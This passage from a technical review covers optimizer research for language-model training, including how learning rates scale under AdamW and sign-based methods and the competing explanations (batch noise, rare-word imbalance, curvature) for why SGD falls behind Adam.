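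The best learning rate also depends on the schedule. Li and colleagues found that the best peak rate was lower for runs that decayed to a tenth of the peak than for runs that decayed to a fixed 0.00001. In the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues, the best rate measured after the final decay was up to four times the best rate measured before it. Zhou and colleagues fitted losses from the constant phase, before any decay, so their formula estimates the best rate for that phase rather than for a run that includes decay.

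Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, question the power law. They kept the depth at 12 layers and the batch at about 520,000 tokens, and varied the width from 256 to 2,048 and the data from 5 to 100 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the best AdamW rates flattened out at large sizes instead of following a straight line, so a power law fitted to small runs gave rates that were too low. In one test, they predicted the rate for the widest model from smaller models that together used 21% of its compute. The widest model would have needed 7.9% more compute to make up for the low predicted rate.

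Their explanation involves weight decay. Normalization layers make a network's output depend on the direction of most weight matrices but not on their length. An update of a given size changes the direction of a long weight vector less than that of a short one. Weight decay and the updates bring the length to a steady value after about 1/(2ηw) steps, where w is the weight decay. At w = 0.1, that is 5,000 steps for η = 0.001 but about 328,000 steps for η = 0.000015, more than in any of their runs.

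The turning per step is proportional to η before the length settles and to √η afterwards. If the best amount of turning falls as D^(−a), the learning rate must therefore fall as D^(−a) before the length settles and as D^(−2a) afterwards. Longer training favours lower rates, at which the length takes longer to settle, so the line bends. Fitting the turning per step instead of the learning rate cut the extra compute in the same test from 7.9% to 2.2%. The exponent of an AdamW fit thus depends partly on weight decay, which is unrelated to taking signs.

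### No matching grid for SGD

A fitted exponent is not enough to identify its cause, even when it matches a theory. Ajroldi and colleagues' fixed-batch fit gives n^(−1.06), which is close to the 1/n ceiling that aligned updates impose on Adam's learning rate for hidden layers. But batch noise can also produce a 1/n scaling. In the power-law regression, which has no hidden layers, batch noise makes signSGD's best rate for a fixed number of steps fall as M^(−1/2) when α is above 1/2, and this is 1/n if M grows as n².

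Running the same grid with SGD would help, because the two theories predict different changes when the optimizer changes. Almost nobody does this, since a grid takes a lot of compute (Li and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours) and developers don't plan to train large models with SGD. The main exception is *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, whose width sweeps kept the batch size fixed. The Muon study by Li, Wang and colleagues includes a language-model experiment that tested SGD and Muon at the same seven learning rates. It compares how fast the lowest loss falls as data increases, and it used a single model size of about 100 million parameters, so it gives no exponent for how the best rate changes with size.

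## Why SGD falls behind in language-model training

Few developers train language models with SGD, because it usually ends with a much higher loss than Adam at the batch sizes they use. One explanation is batch noise. Occasional very large errors in the gradient could throw SGD off course, while sign-like updates limit their effect. The other is that the curvature of the loss may differ so much between weights that no single learning rate suits them all. A larger batch reduces the noise but leaves the curvature unchanged, so researchers can test the two explanations by varying the batch size.

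### Training without batch noise

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues noticed that gradient errors have heavier tails in language models than in image classifiers, and that Adam's lead over SGD is also larger there. They proposed that the heavy tails cause the lead. In 2023, Kunstner and colleagues tested this explanation on two image tasks and three language tasks by raising the batch size about fourfold at a time until each batch contained nearly the whole dataset. They retuned the learning rate at every batch size and ran each setting with three random seeds.

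On the language tasks, the gap between SGD and Adam stayed the same or grew as batch size increased, though it should have closed if gradient noise were the cause. SGD's loss fell at much the same rate per step at most batch sizes, so cleaner gradients hardly helped it, while Adam reached a given loss in fewer steps with larger batches. Full-batch runs take far fewer steps, which could distort the comparison, but the gap also grew with batch size when Kunstner and colleagues compared runs after similar numbers of steps.

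The next experiments tested sign descent, which uses the same update as signSGD and has no batch noise when the batch is the full dataset. At small batch sizes it did poorly, sometimes worse than plain SGD. At full batch, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam. Normalized gradient descent, which keeps the gradient's direction but gives every step the same length, stopped improving at a smaller batch size than sign descent did. Much of Adam's advantage therefore comes from the direction of its steps.

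The poor results at small batches agree with the noisy-label regression, where reducing the batch size B shrinks signSGD's average movement in proportion to √B but does not shrink SGD's.

These experiments show that the gap can occur without batch noise. They don't rule out that heavy-tailed noise contributes to it at small batch sizes. Each task used only one model size, so the experiments don't show how the best learning rate changes with size.

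### Rare words and the learning-rate ceiling

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces the gap between SGD and Adam to word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Most words are rare, but together the rare words make up a large part of any text. The team trained GPT-2 Small with both optimizers and divided the training text into ten equal parts by word frequency. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

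A simplified problem shows why SGD falls behind. Each word k has one weight wₖ, and the loss is the sum of πₖwₖ²/2, where πₖ is the word's frequency. Each step of gradient descent multiplies wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ, where η is the learning rate. The weight of the most common word overshoots when η is above 1/π₁ and diverges when η is above 2/π₁. If that word makes up 5% of the text, its best learning rate is 1/0.05 = 20. At that rate, the weight of a word that appears once in 100,000 words shrinks by 0.02% per step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve. Sign descent moves both weights by η per step, regardless of frequency.

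SGD's slow progress on rare words matters in language modeling because those words together account for a large share of the loss. Slow progress on the rare class would matter little in a problem with two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, because that class contributes only 1% of the examples.

To test whether imbalance causes the gap, the researchers created it in image data. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to the ten classes of MNIST, so that half the data belonged to rare classes. With exact gradients, Adam made progress on the rare half, but gradient descent made almost none. On ImageNet subsets, SGD and Adam performed similarly when the classes were equally common, but Adam did better when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

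Even when classes are imbalanced, gradient descent learns every class quickly if the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason SGD falls behind.

*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) finds the same problem in an even simpler model, which learns only how often each word occurs. Sign descent provably converges faster than gradient descent on this model, but batch noise adds terms to the guarantees that can hide the advantage. Larger batches reduce these terms.

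The ceiling in the simplified problem depends on the frequency of the most common word, which doesn't change when a network gets wider. The relevant size in that problem is the vocabulary size, so rare words can explain why SGD is slow at a given network size without explaining why its best learning rate falls with width.

### A two-word model with a growing vocabulary

Kunstner and Bach work out the effect of vocabulary size in a bigram model, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. For a vocabulary of d words, the model is a d × d table of weights. The best value for the weight in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. Training uses exact gradients and squared error, and all the weights start at zero.

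The curvature along every weight in row i is πᵢ, the frequency of word i. Kunstner and Bach assume that these frequencies and the sorted probabilities within each row both follow Zipf's law. The most common word then has frequency π₁ = 1/z, where z = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or about ln d + 0.58.

For gradient descent they set η = 1/π₁. Each step then multiplies the errors in row k by 1 − 1/k, so after t steps the model has learned roughly the 2t most common words. Row k holds a share of the initial loss proportional to 1/k, which means that the words ranked 10 to 100 contribute about as much as those ranked 100 to 1,000. The fraction of the loss that remains is

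r = 1 − log(2t)/log(d), which gives t = ½ d^(1−r)

Removing half of the loss takes about √d/2 steps. Removing 90% of it takes d^0.9/2, which grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary.

Sign descent needs a learning rate that depends on the length of the run. The largest target in each row is π₁, and in T steps a weight can move at most Tη, so η should be close to π₁/T. Most of the d targets in a row are much smaller. Those weights arrive early and then jump back and forth with a typical error of η/2, which adds about dη²/4 to the row's squared error. A lower rate reduces this error but leaves the largest weight short of its target. The rate that balances the two is

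η = π₁ / (T (1 + d/(4T²)))

for runs of at least √d/2 steps. The fraction of the loss that remains is then about 1/(1 + 6.6T²/d), so the number of steps needed for a given fraction grows as √d.

The table shows what these formulas give for removing 90% of the loss.

| Vocabulary d | Gradient descent: η | Gradient descent: steps | Sign descent: η | Sign descent: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 11.0 | 5,700 | 0.00037 | 210 |
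| 128,000 | 12.3 | 19,700 | 0.00016 | 420 |

Gradient descent's learning rate rises slightly as the vocabulary grows, because the most common word becomes a little less frequent. Sign descent's rate falls by a factor of 2.2 when the vocabulary quadruples, mostly because the run is twice as long. With 420 steps at both sizes, it would fall by a factor of only 1.3. In power-law regression, much of the fall in signSGD's best rate also came from longer training.

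Kunstner and Bach put the speedup at about 100-fold for common vocabulary sizes, but the table gives 27-fold at 32,000 words and 47-fold at 128,000. The formulas also describe the limit of a very large vocabulary, which the model approaches slowly under Zipf's law. Adding up the loss word by word for d = 32,000 gives about 3,750 steps for gradient descent, so the speedup there is closer to 18-fold.

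Kunstner and Bach trained the model on word pairs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After they fitted one constant for each optimizer, the number of steps grew with the vocabulary size d as predicted.

The result depends on how quickly word frequencies fall. If they fall as k^(−α), the number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows as follows.

| Frequency decay α | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
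|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | d^α | does not grow |
| between 1/2 and 1 | d^α | √d |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | d^(1−r) | √d |
| above 1 | does not grow | √d |

Sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when α is above 1, but *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) reports values of α below 1 for two text datasets, OpenWebText2 and WikiText-2. At α = 0.9, the number of steps gradient descent needs would grow as d^0.9, so sign descent would keep its advantage.

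The theory leaves out batch noise, momentum and cross-entropy. It also doesn't predict how the learning rate should change with width, because a developer can widen a network without changing its vocabulary. But *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) finds that the best learning rate in real language models does depend on vocabulary size, so muP's rule for the embedding layer does not carry a tuned rate over to a new model size.

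### Lower bounds with uneven noise

Batch noise can still give sign updates an advantage. In the regression problem studied by Wang and colleagues, gradient noise that is larger in high-curvature directions makes signSGD learn the slow directions sooner. In *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026) find another advantage when the noise is concentrated in a few weights.

Tao and colleagues compare how many examples each optimizer needs to make the gradient small. If "small" refers to the gradient's length, no sign method can beat SGD by more than a constant factor on the hardest smooth problems. They instead use G, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They also limit the curvature differently, using a constant L that bounds how far the loss can bend away from a straight line when no weight moves by more than a given amount.

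Let Δ be the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, σᵢ the standard deviation of the noise in weight i, and S = σ₁ + … + σ_d. Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed to reach a given G is

signSGD: LΔ/G² + S²LΔ/G⁴

SGD: at least dLΔ/G² + χS²LΔ/G⁴

where

χ = d (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d)²

The factor χ measures how concentrated the noise is. It is 1 if all the weights have equal noise and d if one weight has all of it. If 10 of 1,000 weights have equal noise and the rest have none, χ is 100.

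Noise accounts for only part of SGD's disadvantage, because the term without noise is also d times larger for SGD. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic function of 5,000 weights, one with a curvature of 1,000 and the rest with a curvature of 1. The high-curvature weight limits SGD's learning rate for all the others, as the most common word did in the rare-word problem, and signSGD does better.

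The SGD bound describes only the hardest problem of this kind. The Optax function, for example, has equal curvatures and no noise, and signSGD has no advantage over SGD on it at any d.

The signSGD bound does not contain d, but L and S can both grow with the model. If the weights don't interact, L is at most the sum of their curvatures. Adding up the one-step signSGD bound of Balles and colleagues over T steps gives

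average G ≤ Δ/(ηT) + ηL/2 + a noise term that does not depend on η

The best learning rate for this bound is η = √(2Δ/(LT)). If a larger model adds weights with similar curvatures, L grows in proportion to d and the best learning rate falls as 1/√d. The rate need not fall if the added weights have rapidly decreasing curvatures, because L then levels off.

Tao and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, and two language models, nanoGPT and LLaMA. SignSGD and Muon reached lower training losses than SGD on the language models, while SGD did slightly better than signSGD on the image classifier. The researchers measured gradient noise at five stages of the SGD runs, and χ was larger for the language models at every stage. This agrees with the theory, but the image and language models also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise. They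 trained only one size of each model, so the results don't show whether χ grows with size.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) revisits the idea from 2020 with a noise model that closely matches the noise in language-model training. In its nanoGPT runs, Lion trained 1.07 times as fast as AdamW and Muon 1.32 times as fast. Because those runs compare sign-based optimizers with AdamW, they provide little evidence about why SGD falls behind.

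### Small batches bring SGD close to Adam

Two studies from 2025 looked for conditions in which SGD works. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, split into passages of 512 tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. The table gives their results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

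| Passages per step | Steps | Adam: perplexity | SGD: perplexity | Adam: best rate | SGD: best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39,700 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 28.2 | 33.1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.4 | 65.9 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The gap in loss between the optimizers grows from 0.07 to 0.81. With 16 times as many passages per step, each run takes a sixteenth as many steps, so the learning rate has to rise to make up for the lost steps. Adam's best rate rose fivefold, close to the fourfold increase that the square-root rule predicts. The linear rule for SGD predicts a rate of 8 at the largest batch, but SGD's best rate there was still 0.5. Its best momentum also fell from 0.98 to 0.95, so SGD took fewer steps and its total movement per gradient was 2.5 times smaller.

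When the researchers fixed the number of steps instead of the number of tokens, SGD kept improving with longer training and could eventually match Adam. They conclude that SGD's critical batch size is close to 1. In Wang and colleagues' regression theory, SGD also has a much smaller critical batch size than signSGD.

Srećković and colleagues also retested the rare-word explanation. With 1,024 passages per step, SGD lagged furthest on rare words, but with 64 that lag disappeared, even though the word frequencies were the same. They conclude that uneven word frequencies alone do not produce a gap. However, the rare-word explanation also predicts a smaller gap at small batches. In the one-weight-per-word problem, what a model learns about word k depends on ηπₖT, the product of the learning rate, the word's frequency and the number of steps. Over the same amount of text, batches of 64 give 16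 times as many steps as batches of 1,024. At the same learning rate, rare words therefore get 16 times as much training.

To find out why SGD falls behind Adam at large batches, the team combined the direction of Adam's step with the length of SGD's, and vice versa. The first combination performed about as well as Adam, and the second about as badly as SGD. Capping the largest 10% of the entries in SGD's momentum narrowed its gap with Adam. The cap affected normalization layers most, but large entries appeared in every layer.

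SGD even beat Adam on a 410-million-weight model with 8 passages per step and on a billion-weight model with 16. But these runs probably understate Adam's performance, because they kept β₂ at 0.95. Marek and colleagues found that small batches need a much higher β₂, so that Adam's average of squared gradients covers the same number of tokens. If β₂ is 0.95 for 512 passages, it should be about 0.9999 for one. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than larger ones, adjusting β₂ removed the difference.

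On a model with 124 million weights and tuned learning rates, SGD with one passage per step did slightly worse than AdamW with 512 passages per step. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD matched AdamW, but the AdamW run used default settings, and Adam with one passage per step did better than both. Batches of one or two passages also cut hardware utilisation by 30% to 70%, so developers have little reason to train this way.

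Both studies show that SGD can train models with about a billion weights, but neither measures how SGD's best learning rate depends on model size. The larger models were trained with different batch sizes and token budgets, and in some cases on different data, so the results can't isolate the effect of size.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) compares the existing explanations in one experimental setup and finds that none fully accounts for the gap between the two optimizers. With a fixed number of training examples, SGD does better at small batch sizes and Adam does better at large ones. The paper explains this shift with a model that combines curvature and noise. Depending on the relative size of the two, the model predicts either that the better optimizer changes at some batch size or that one optimizer is better at every batch size.

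*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) attributes most of the gap between SGD and Adam to the learning rate. SGD needs a much higher rate than it can normally tolerate. Correcting irregularities in its gradients makes such a rate possible and closes most of the gap. These irregularities get worse as the batch grows.
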